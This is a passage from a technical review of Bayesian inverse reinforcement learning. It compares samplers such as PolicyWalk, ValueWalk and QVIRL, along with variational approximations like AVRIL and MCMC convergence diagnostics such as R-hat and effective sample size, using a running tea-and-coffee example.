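The theorem allows $b$ to be a larger constant, but the number of steps grows with $e^{2b}$. At the midpoint between the tea-and-coffee peaks, both drinks are worth about 0.2 and the log-likelihood is about 80 lower than at the peaks, so $b$ is at least 80 and $e^{2b}$ is at least $10^{69}$.

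Ramachandran and Amir argue that requiring small rewards is "not really a restriction", because the analyst can compute the mean from the samples and then multiply it by a constant without changing the optimal policy. That is true, but limiting the rewards to small values has already changed the posterior.

We can check this with the first kitchen example. If we divide every reward by 100, entering has a reward of $-0.01$ and tea is worth 0, 0.01 or 0.02. With $\beta$ still at 5, three entries now give posterior probabilities of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, compared with almost 0, 0.11 and 0.89 in the original problem. Multiplying the rewards by 100 again restores the units but not the lost evidence, so the mean value of tea is 1.05 instead of 1.89. The analyst could recover the original posterior by raising $\beta$ to 500, but that would also return $\beta R_{\max}$ and $b$ to their original values.

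The theorem therefore applies to posteriors that the data have hardly moved from the prior, but not to the ones an analyst would want to use.

### Fewer states and a cooler chain

PolicyWalk also spends much of its time on states far from any the person visited. How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, focus the sampling on states similar to those in the demonstrations and report much faster convergence without a loss of quality.

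The modified algorithm picks a state at random, then keeps it with a probability that falls with its distance from the demonstrated states. If it discards the state, it picks again. It can change the reward only of a state it keeps. With a wide setting, it might keep a state three cells away from the demonstrations about 1% as often as a demonstrated one. With a narrow setting, it keeps even a neighbouring cell so rarely (about once in $10^{22}$) that in practice the cell's reward never changes.

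This doesn't change the long-run distribution, because the probability of keeping a state doesn't depend on the current rewards. In any real run, though, the rewards of distant states stay at their starting values, the peak of the prior. The samples therefore make these rewards look certain, even though their true posterior is often nearly as wide as the prior.

Unvisited states can still be informative. In the three-by-three grid of Bajgar and colleagues, the demonstrator never stepped on the tile worth −30, yet nearly all the posterior probability was on that tile having a lower reward than the two tiles beneath it. The problem is worse in the tea-and-coffee example, because the analyst never sees the person drink anything. A narrow setting would fix both drinks' rewards at zero, so neither peak could appear.

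How and Michini's second change is a cooling schedule. The algorithm raises the ratio of posterior heights to the power $1/T$ before deciding whether to accept, and lowers the temperature $T$ as the run proceeds. At a fixed temperature, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to

$$p(R|D)^{1/T}$$

In the test on a 225-state grid, $1/T$ started at 25 and rose by 1 every 50 iterations. Raising a Gaussian posterior to the power of 25 makes its standard deviation five times too small. In the first kitchen example, the same power would raise the odds of $t = 2$ over $t = 1$ from about 8 to more than $10^{22}$. The valley between tea and coffee would become 25 times as deep in log density, so the chain would be less likely to cross it. Raising the temperature, known as tempering, has the opposite effect.

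Cooling sped up the search for a good policy about threefold on that grid, and about tenfold when combined with the focus on relevant states. But the measure was how often the inferred policy disagreed with the demonstrator's actions, and a single good reward function can score well on that. Using cooling explicitly for optimisation is more natural. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) does this for rewards that depend on the history as well as the current state, using a form of simulated annealing to maximise the posterior.

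### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Markov chain that moves by random steps has to compromise on step size. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the chain rejects most large steps, while small steps give tightly correlated samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that still end in probable regions.

It treats the reward function as the position of a ball on a surface of height $U(R) = -\log p(R|D)$, so the peaks of the posterior become hollows. The algorithm gives the ball a random push $m$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and simulates its motion without friction:

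$$\frac{dR}{dt} = m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -\nabla U(R)$$

After a while, the algorithm stops the ball and proposes its new position. Exact motion would conserve the total energy $H = U + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$, and the algorithm would accept every proposal. But a computer simulates the motion in short steps, which introduces error. The algorithm corrects for this by accepting the proposal with probability $\min\{1, e^{H - H'}\}$, where $H$ and $H'$ are the energies at the start and end of the path. Bajgar and colleagues use a popular variant, the no-U-turn sampler, which ends each path when the ball starts to double back.

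Conservation of energy also keeps the ball in its hollow. The lowest pass to the coffee side is 42.6 units above the bottom of the hollow at the tea peak. With two unknowns, a random push has energy of at least $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, so the chance of a push strong enough to take a ball from the bottom over the pass is about 3 in $10^{19}$. With more unknowns, a push has more total energy, on average half a unit for each unknown. But it spreads that energy over all the rewards, and in general only the part that moves $t$ and $c$ helps the ball over this pass.

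The gradient near one peak doesn't show whether another peak exists. For comparison with their own method, Bajgar and colleagues built a Hamiltonian version of PolicyWalk and computed its gradient as if the optimal policy were fixed. This is valid almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the rewards rarely changes the optimal policy. But near the tea peak, the person enters the kitchen for tea, so the value of entering is $t - 1$ and its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero, even though a high value for coffee would explain the entries just as well.

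### ValueWalk: from Q-values to rewards

Both versions of PolicyWalk propose rewards and then have to plan in order to find the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues reverse the order in ValueWalk. It proposes Q-values, from which the Bellman equation gives the rewards directly:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In the earlier example of tea that arrives a step late, setting off had a Q-value of 0.8 and the tea had a Q-value of 2. The reward for setting off is therefore $0.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = -1$, which can be calculated without planning. The Boltzmann likelihood is then computed directly from the Q-values, and the prior from the rewards.

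The prior needs one correction, because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. Let $\bar P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state and action to each next state and its best action. Then $R = (I - \gamma \bar P)Q$, and the prior density for Q-values is

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

Suppose a person in a room can stay, which brings them back to the same choice, or leave for good. If leaving is best, the determinant is 1. If staying is best, the reward for staying is $1-\gamma$ times its Q-value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the determinant is 0.1. Without the correction, the sampler would give ten times too much weight to reward functions that make staying best, relative to those that make leaving best.

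Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to their samples. That may not carry over to a posterior with rival modes. Within a region where the policy stays the same, the determinant is constant, so it matters precisely when the sampler has to weigh accounts with different policies against each other. (Their gradient calculation replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, for which this determinant is itself only approximately right.)

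For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that computes Q-values, such as a small neural network. It estimates the average over next states by sampling those states. If the analyst has recorded trajectories but no model of the environment, ValueWalk uses the single recorded next state.

The main test used the three-by-three grid and its 50 demonstration steps. Bajgar and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with each Hamiltonian method, after 100 warm-up steps, and a million with the original PolicyWalk. Using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of samples of one quantity, they found no significant difference between PolicyWalk and ValueWalk on any of the nine rewards. They then measured speed on larger versions of the grid, in seconds per effective sample (the equivalent of one independent draw).

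| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take about 68 hours to produce 1,000 effective samples, its Hamiltonian version 5 hours, and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Gradients account for a 13-fold speedup, and the change to Q-values for a further 24-fold speedup.

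The agreement on nine rewards is good evidence that the two calculations target the same distribution, since they work so differently. It is weaker evidence that they explored all of it, because PolicyWalk's small steps and ValueWalk's simulated motion would both fail to cross the same regions of low probability. The R-hat values of at most 1.01 that Bajgar and colleagues report for the Hamiltonian methods come from chains with the same limitation.

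Sampling Q-values instead of rewards does not remove a valley between two peaks. Each set of rewards has exactly one set of optimal Q-values, and vice versa, and a small change in either makes only a small change in the other. Any continuous path between the peaks in Q-values is therefore also a continuous path in rewards. In the tea-and-coffee example, the Q-values equal the rewards, $t$ and $c$, because nothing follows the drink. ValueWalk would sample one of the two peaks very efficiently, but it would still have to cross the valley to reach the other.

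### Corrections that build on one another

Everything so far assumes that the Boltzmann denominator is a sum over a few actions. Someone who guides a robot arm by hand is choosing among a continuum of whole trajectories, and the denominator becomes an integral over every trajectory $\xi$ they could have shown:

$$Z(\theta) = \int e^{\beta R(\xi,\theta)}\,d\xi$$

$Z$ depends on $\theta$, the unknown parameters of the reward function, so unlike $p(D)$ it doesn't cancel from the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. Hoegerman and Losey show in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* that ignoring $Z$ is safe only when it is the same for every $\theta$, which is rarely true in practice.

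They adopt a method from statistics called Double Metropolis-Hastings, which gets rid of $Z$ with the help of invented data. An outer chain proposes $\theta'$ near the current $\theta$. An inner chain then generates an imaginary demonstration $x$ of the kind that a person with parameters $\theta'$ might give. With one real demonstration $\xi$, the acceptance ratio is

$$\frac{P(\theta')\,P(\xi|\theta')\,P(x|\theta)}{P(\theta)\,P(\xi|\theta)\,P(x|\theta')}$$

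Both $Z(\theta)$ and $Z(\theta')$ now appear once above the line and once below, so they cancel.

The method also suits corrections that depend on each other. People who push a robot back on course often react to how their last push turned out, so multiplying a separate probability for each push would be wrong. Hoegerman and Losey score the whole series at once, for example by adding up the rewards of the corrected trajectories and subtracting the squared distances between consecutive ones. The inner chain then generates a whole series. For independent demonstrations, their algorithm generates one trajectory and counts it once for every real demonstration. This also cancels $Z$, but an exact method would need a new trajectory for each demonstration.

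In a study with ten participants and three tasks, Hoegerman and Losey told participants which reward function to teach and therefore knew the right answer. Treating the corrections as dependent reduced the error. With that model, Double Metropolis-Hastings gave estimates closer to the assigned parameters than ignoring $Z$, estimating it from random trajectories or replacing it with its largest term. They measured the error of the posterior mean, which gives little information about the spread of the samples or about missing modes.

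Inventing data would not help the outer chain move from tea to coffee, because that chain still proposes only nearby parameters. The inner chain also moves in small steps, starting from a real demonstration. If it stops too early, the invented data will be too similar to what the person did, and the acceptance ratio will be wrong.

### Several people, or several intentions

Gibbs sampling redraws one unknown, or one block of unknowns, at a time from its distribution given all the others. It can change a value by any amount in a single move. But if it redrew $t$ and $c$ separately, it would stay at one peak, as PolicyWalk does with a large $\delta$, because changing either drink's value alone makes one of the person's choices inexplicable.

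The method is more useful when the demonstrations reflect several reward functions. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested dividing the observations into groups and explaining each with a much simpler reward function. The grouping is then one more unknown to sample.

Katupilla and Lakshminath alternate between two updates. The first assigns each demonstration in turn to an existing group or to a new one whose reward weights are drawn from the prior. The probability of choosing an existing group is proportional to the group's size times the likelihood of the demonstration under that group's reward function. For a new group, a constant $\kappa$ replaces the group's size. The second update makes a small random change to each group's weights and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

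Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the demonstrations among several processors, which each made one pass before the program merged the results. Eight processors cut the time for 100 passes from 41 seconds to 8.6, but the score for correct grouping fell from 0.80 with one processor to 0.14 with eight and 0.035 with sixteen. Each processor changed the group weights independently, and the merging step treated two copies of a group as different if their weights differed by more than a millionth, so the runs with sixteen processors produced 16 to 18 groups where there should have been two. They propose updating the weights on a single processor, which should remove the fault.

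Unlike gradients, the grouping could in principle move a chain between the tea and coffee modes. Suppose the 20 entries and 20 refusals came as 20 short demonstrations, each with one entry and one refusal, and all of them start in a group whose weights describe a tea lover. One demonstration can open a new group with weights drawn from the prior, and these may well describe a coffee lover. The others can then move across one by one, because both groups explain each demonstration equally well, until the tea group is empty. No group ever needs the impossible compromise of weights that favor both drinks equally. An analyst who is sure there is only one person with one taste could keep only the draws in which all the demonstrations share a group, and these follow the ordinary posterior for a single reward function. This requires a $\kappa$ small enough for such draws to be common.

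Moving demonstrations one at a time can still be slow, which may explain why one run ended with three groups instead of two. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest adding split-merge moves, which divide a group or join two groups in a single step.

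## Choosing a faster approximation instead of sampling

Even an efficient sampler such as ValueWalk can be slow. Bajgar and colleagues ran it for between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, while the approximate method AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. To save time, an analyst can look for a single reward function, replace the likelihood with an estimate that takes less computation, or fit a simple distribution to the posterior. In the tea and coffee example, each shortcut produces a different error.

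### The most probable reward function

Choi and Kim use gradient ascent to find the most probable reward function. Their algorithm starts from some reward function, computes the optimal policy for it, finds which small change in the rewards would raise the posterior fastest, makes that change and repeats. Planning takes the most computation, so the algorithm stores each policy it finds, together with the inequalities that define which reward functions make that policy optimal. If a later reward function satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the algorithm reuses the matching policy.

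The policies computed from these peaks were usually good. Choi and Kim found that they did better than policies computed from PolicyWalk's posterior mean in seven of eight combinations of problem and prior. The largest gap came in the 24-by-24 grid described earlier, with the Gaussian prior. There the mean's policy fell short of the best possible value by 2.21 and the peak's policy by 0.16, although the two sets of estimated weights were about equally accurate. A chain that had not run for long enough would also give a poor mean, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to using the mean itself.

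Choi and Kim also prove that several older IRL methods, including the maximum entropy method, amount to searching for the peak of a posterior with a particular prior and likelihood. Someone who uses one of those methods has therefore chosen a prior, perhaps without knowing it.

Reporting only the highest peak of the posterior leaves out the spread and any sign of a second peak. Which peak is highest can also depend on whether the analyst describes the problem in rewards or Q-values. In the earlier example of a person who can stay in a room or leave, switching from rewards to Q-values made the prior density ten times lower where staying was best. A peak where staying is best could therefore be the higher of two in rewards and the lower in Q-values. The probability in the region around each peak does not change, which is a good reason to compare peaks by that probability instead of by height.

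### Estimating the likelihood from other people's records

Sometimes an analyst has records of other people whose reward functions are already known. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, give the example of hospital notes in which doctors write down the goal of a treatment. Their method uses such records to estimate the likelihood directly, by kernel density estimation, which treats an observation as likely if many similar ones are on record. With $m$ recorded steps $(s_j, a_j)$ from people with reward functions $R_j$, the estimate is

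$$\hat p(s,a|R) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j(R)\, K\!\left(\frac{d_s((s,a),(s_j,a_j))}{h}\right), \qquad w_j(R) = \frac{K'(d_r(R,R_j)/h')}{\sum_{l} K'(d_r(R,R_l)/h')}$$

Here $d_s$ and $d_r$ measure distance, $K$ and $K'$ are bell-shaped functions that shrink with distance, and $h$ and $h'$ set how quickly they shrink. The method evaluates a candidate reward function based on what people with similar reward functions did.

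The formula contains no Q-values, so it needs no planning. But it replaces only the likelihood, and Mandyam and colleagues still draw samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They prove that the posterior concentrates on reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one, as the numbers of recorded steps and of the new person's demonstrations both grow without limit. The proof does not establish how fast this happens, and it requires the known reward functions to cover the space of possible ones well.

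Their experiments are far from meeting that condition. In a two-by-two grid, they used two known reward functions, one with a reward of 1 in the first state and the other with a reward of 1 in the second. The new person's only reward was in the fourth state. With the Gaussian kernels they describe, the weights $w_j$ then depend only on the difference between the rewards in the first two states, so the likelihood provides no information about the reward in the fourth. Mandyam and colleagues nevertheless report samples concentrated near all the true rewards. The formula and their uniform prior cannot produce that result, so their program probably differs from the published description.

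Suppose coverage in the tea-and-coffee example is so thin that the only records come from one known tea lover and one known coffee lover, who both enter the kitchen and both refuse the tray. The approximation gives someone halfway between them a weighted average of these two identical records, and therefore the same likelihood as either. The low-likelihood region between them disappears, so a chain can cross freely through tastes that no one who behaved this way could have.

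The method looks more useful when there are only a few unknowns. Mandyam and colleagues simulated sepsis treatment, compressed 46 measurements of each patient into three features, and used records from four known reward functions. With fewer than 1,000 demonstration steps from the new doctor, the inferred rewards led to better treatment policies than AVRIL's did. In a five-by-five grid with 25 separate rewards, the posterior mean still pointed to the correct corner but was inaccurate for some other states.

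### Fitting a simple distribution

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and looks for the member $q$ that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(R)\,\log\frac{q(R)}{p(R|D)}\,dR$$

It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. We can't compute it directly, because it contains the unknown denominator $p(D)$. But minimising it is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound,

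$$\mathcal F(q) = \mathbb E_q[\log p(D|R)] - D_{KL}(q(R)\,\|\,p(R))$$

The first term favors a $q$ that explains the demonstrations, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. The bound and the divergence from the posterior add up to $\log p(D)$, which does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The order of $q$ and $p$ in the divergence matters a lot when the posterior has two modes. The integral weights every point by $q$, so the penalty is large where $q$ puts probability and the posterior has almost none. Regions where $q$ puts no probability add nothing to the integral, however much posterior probability they contain.

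If we fit a single Gaussian to the tea-and-coffee posterior by minimising the divergence, it covers only one of the two peaks. If it lies on the tea side, which holds half the probability, leaving out the coffee side adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the divergence, however deep the valley between the peaks is. By direct calculation, the best Gaussian on the tea side is centred near $t = 2.3$, $c = -2.5$, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.7, and its total divergence is about 1.1. A Gaussian stretched over both peaks has to put some probability in the valley, and the best one has a divergence of nearly 8.

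The fitted Gaussian gives the coffee side a probability of about one in a million, but the true probability is one half. Its 90% interval for the value of tea, about 1.6 to 3.0, contains only about 40% of the posterior. More entries and refusals would make the stretched Gaussian worse.

Reversing the divergence to $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ would give a Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the posterior. It would cover both peaks, but its own peak would be at the posterior mean, which lies in the valley between the two. A mixture of two Gaussians could describe both peaks if the optimiser found them.

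### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought variational inference to this problem with AVRIL. It trains two neural networks together. One takes a state and gives a mean and a variance for the reward there. The other gives Q-values, from which AVRIL predicts the person's choices. For each recorded step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, the objective to maximise is

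$$\log P(a|s,Q) - D_{KL}(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The last term links the networks, because $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the reward that the Q-values imply. AVRIL does no planning inside its training loop, so it trains once, whereas a sampler might have to solve thousands of planning problems.

AVRIL's weakness is that it learns only one set of Q-values, although a posterior contains many reward functions, each with its own Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar call training a single set alongside the whole distribution "theoretically suspect". *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adapts AVRIL's objective to language models, describes a related difficulty. An ordinary Q-network learns from a fixed reward function, but here the reward function keeps changing while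 the Q-network learns.

We can work out how wide AVRIL's posterior will be in a simple case. Take a standard normal prior, and suppose the mean reward agrees with the reward that the Q-values imply. The variance $\sigma^2$ then enters the objective only through

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\log\sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

which is largest at $\sigma^2 = 1-\lambda$. The number of demonstrations does not appear. With $\lambda$ near 0 the posterior has the width of the prior, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it shrinks to a point. A tuning constant therefore sets the apparent certainty about what the person wants.

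Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity to $\lambda$ in a three-by-three grid, although the exact threshold depends on how a program counts the terms. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it was between 40 and 64 in samples from ValueWalk. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine. They note that Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing $\lambda$.

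AVRIL can still imitate people well. On hospital records, Chan and van der Schaar found that it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods they tried. The records contain no true reward function, though, to compare with its estimates. In a small grid, its uncertainty was highest in the states the demonstrator had rarely visited, as it should be. But the original AVRIL never updates rewards outside the demonstrations, so this pattern shows only that it did not update its estimates for those states.

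### QVIRL

QVIRL (Bajgar et al., 2026) puts the distribution on the Q-values instead. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the Q-value's mean and standard deviation, plus a short list of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with the others. Together these define one joint Gaussian. The correlations are essential because all the Q-values in a state can rise or fall together without changing the person's choices.

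Getting from Q-values to rewards requires the value of the best next action, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the mean of the larger one is exactly

$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\phi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method then treats the maximum as a Gaussian with that mean and variance, compares it with the next action, and carries on until it has included all of them.

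Before anyone observes the person in the kitchen, for example, tea and coffee each have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Clark's formulas give the better drink a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.65. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. Here it would give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, which ignores the advantage of having a choice.

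A second approximation gives the probability of each observed choice, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. With $\beta = 5$, if the difference between two options' Q-values is known to be exactly 1, the person picks the higher-valued option with probability 0.993. If the difference is uncertain, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, QVIRL's formula gives 0.85.

QVIRL adds up the logarithms of these averaged probabilities, whereas the evidence lower bound averages the logarithms. Its objective is therefore similar to the standard one but more lenient towards a wide distribution. In a rough calculation for tea and coffee, a Gaussian on one side, which leaves out the second drink, still scores better, though by a smaller margin. The Q-values of the two drinks are $t$ and $c$, so a single Gaussian over Q-values has the same limitation as one over rewards.

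### The test on 100 grids

The main test used the 100 eight-by-eight grids from the opening section, with 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference. To help AVRIL, Bajgar and colleagues adapted it to use the known transition probabilities and chose $\lambda$ to bring it as close as possible to the reference on ten other grids.

They then computed two policies from each posterior. One maximises the average return (the total discounted reward). The other is more cautious and maximises the average return over the worst tenth of reward functions in the posterior. Returns are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 is the best possible.

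| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's choice probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| True return, average-return policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return, cautious policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |
| Worst-10% return, average-return policy | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Worst-10% return, cautious policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

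AVRIL's average-return policy did worse than acting at random. QVIRL came close to ValueWalk on true return but lagged by more than ten points in the worst tenth of cases. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less well than its centre, as one would expect from a Gaussian.

QVIRL's advantage over AVRIL was much smaller for predicted choices than for the rewards themselves. Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of predicted choices are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. QVIRL's predictions were 0.21 from the reference and AVRIL's were 0.25. For the rewards, the average distances were 0.49 for QVIRL and 1.70 for AVRIL.

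These distances are only as reliable as the ValueWalk samples used as the reference. Bajgar and colleagues say that ValueWalk samples the true posterior "given enough compute", but the QVIRL paper reports no convergence check for the 5,000 samples. If ValueWalk and QVIRL missed the same mode, the distance between them would not reveal it. The worst-10% returns have the same problem because they use ValueWalk's samples as the possible reward functions. The coverage figures and true returns depend less on ValueWalk because they use the rewards that generated the demonstrations.

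Coverage averaged over a whole grid can also hide errors in the states that matter most. In each grid, the 10% of states with the highest rewards became goals that end the episode, but they had the same prior as every other state. About half of these goals should therefore have true rewards above the prior's 90% range, and the intervals will miss those rewards unless the demonstrations raise the estimates.

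The simulated demonstrators also followed the Boltzmann model exactly, with the same $\beta$ that the methods assumed. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with wrong values of $\beta$, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best action most accurately when it assumed a lower $\beta$ than the true one, meaning a less rational demonstrator. Overall, a slight underestimate of $\beta$ did less harm than an overestimate.

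### Choosing the next demonstration, and larger problems

A posterior can also guide the choice of what to observe next. In the grids, Bajgar and colleagues had each method repeatedly choose the starting state for a new five-step demonstration so as to learn as much as possible about the rewards. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk over as many as 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In the tea and coffee example, however, a method whose posterior was concentrated on a preference for tea would assign little value to observing a choice between the two drinks, the only observation that could correct it.

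QVIRL's main advantage is that it also works on problems too large for ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on raw images from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations for each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. QVIRL predicted the demonstrator's actions in games not used in training much better than IQ-Learn did.

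For these larger problems, QVIRL needs a tuning constant of its own. In a small grid, Bayes' theorem fixes the balance between fitting the demonstrations and staying close to the prior. With continuous states or images, QVIRL can compare the posterior with the prior only at a sample of states, and the analyst must choose how much weight to give that comparison. This weight affects the posterior's width, and there are no reference samples on Atari to check the width against.

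## Checking convergence, and what the checks cannot see

Without reference samples, an analyst has to judge a set of samples from the samples themselves. The usual checks are good at finding common problems, such as a chain that is still drifting, samples that carry little information, or chains that disagree. But they compare samples only with each other, not with the posterior, so chains that have all missed the same peak can pass.

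### Trace plots and effective sample size

A trace plot shows the value of one quantity, such as the worth of tea, at each step of a chain. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, repeats the common advice that a good plot looks like a hairy caterpillar, a dense band with no trend and a steady width. Flat stretches mean the chain is rejecting many proposals in a row. A slow wander can mean its steps are too small.

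Effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on how much the draws repeat each other. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between draws $k$ steps apart, then $n$ draws have an effective size of

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k}$$

In the first kitchen example, the chain moves from $t = 2$ to $t = 1$ with probability 0.064 and back with probability 0.5. The correlation between draws $k$ steps apart is therefore about $0.436^k$, and 1,000 draws estimate the mean worth of tea as precisely as 390 independent ones would.

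Effective sample size (ESS) depends on the quantity being estimated. The same chain can estimate the mean precisely and the extremes poorly, which matters for credible intervals. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, 2019) therefore recommend a separate "tail" ESS, the smaller of the effective sample sizes at the 5% and 95% points, which are the ends of a 90% interval.

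### R-hat

R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, compares several chains. Suppose an analyst runs $C$ chains of $n$ draws each and records one quantity. Let $\bar x_j$ be its mean in chain $j$, $\bar x$ the mean over all chains, and $W$ the average variance within a chain. Then

$$V = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j=1}^{C} (\bar x_j - \bar x)^2, \qquad \hat R = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

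$V$ is the variance of the chains' means. If all the chains sample from the same distribution for long enough, their means converge, so $V$ shrinks towards 0 and R-hat approaches 1.

Suppose the worth of tea averages 2 at the tea peak and −2 at the coffee peak, with a variance of 1 around each. An analyst starts two long chains at each peak, and none crosses to the other peak. The four means are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so $V$ is 16/3 and R-hat is about 2.5, which clearly fails the check. If all four chains start at the tea peak instead, the means are all 2 and R-hat is 1.00, even though the samples contain nothing from the half of the posterior in which the person dislikes tea.

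ESS is just as misleading here. Vehtari and colleagues use a version that accounts for differences between chains, which they note is close to the number of modes found when the chains are in different modes. It would be about 2 with two chains at each peak, but could be in the thousands with all four at the tea peak. The true posterior mean is 0, so the estimate from those four chains is off by 2, a squared error of 4. The true variance is 5 (1 within the peaks and 4 between them), so the average of $N$ independent draws has an expected squared error of $5/N$. This equals 4 when $N = 1.25$, so by this measure the thousands of "effective" draws estimate the mean only as accurately as 1.25 independent draws.

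R-hat can also fail when the chains occupy both peaks, if the analyst records the wrong quantity. The total $t + c$, the worth of the better drink and the height of the posterior each have the same distribution at either peak, so R-hat for any of them would be 1.00 with two chains at each peak. Roy mentions a suggestion to apply one single-chain test to the logarithm of the target density when there are many unknowns. In this example, that quantity would not distinguish a tea lover from a coffee lover. The difference $t - c$ is a much better choice.

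By contrast, chains may settle at different points on a ridge and give a high R-hat for the individual rewards, even though they all predict the same behaviour. Whether this matters depends on how the analyst plans to use the rewards.

### Splitting, ranking and folding

Several improvements to R-hat help detect other failures to converge. If all the chains drift upwards together, their means agree even though none has settled. Analysts now cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so a drift appears as a difference between the early and late halves. With two chains at each peak, splitting only lowers R-hat from 2.52 to 2.36.

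Very long tails cause a different problem, because a few extreme draws can make $W$ so large that a real difference between chains disappears. Vehtari and colleagues replace each draw by its rank $r$ among all $S$ draws from all chains, and convert the rank to a score on a normal scale:

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{r - 3/8}{S - 1/4}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a cumulative probability into the matching point of a standard normal distribution. With 4,000 draws, the largest draw gets a score of about 4 whether its value is ten or a million. Computing R-hat from these scores gives about 1.7 for chains divided between tea and coffee, which is still far too high to accept.

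Chains can also have the same centre but different spreads. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws in which one had only a third of the variance of the others, as it might if it never reached the tails. The older R-hat did not detect the difference. They therefore "fold" the draws, replacing each with its distance from the overall median, and calculate R-hat again. Folding alone would not distinguish a chain at the tea peak from one at the coffee peak, because both peaks are equally far from the median, so they report the larger of the two R-hat values.

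"Rank-Normalization, Folding, and Localization" (Vehtari et al., 2021) recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. It also recommends rank plots over trace plots. A rank plot is a histogram of how one chain's draws rank among the draws from all the chains, and it should be roughly flat. If the chains were split evenly between the peaks, those at the tea peak would have nearly all their ranks for the worth of tea in the upper half. If every chain were at the tea peak, all the histograms would be roughly flat even though the chains had missed the other peak.

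The threshold has changed a lot. In a sample of 100 papers that cited Gelman and Rubin in 2017, Vats and Knudson (2020), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, found that 43 used a cutoff of 1.1 and ten used a looser one. They also show that, with a more stable estimate of the variation between chains,

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{C}{\text{ESS}}}$$

An R-hat cutoff of 1.1 accepts about five effective draws per chain, and a cutoff of 1.01 requires about 50. A stricter cutoff makes an analyst take more draws from the region the chains are already exploring, but it provides no evidence about regions they have not reached.

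### Chains that agree and are wrong

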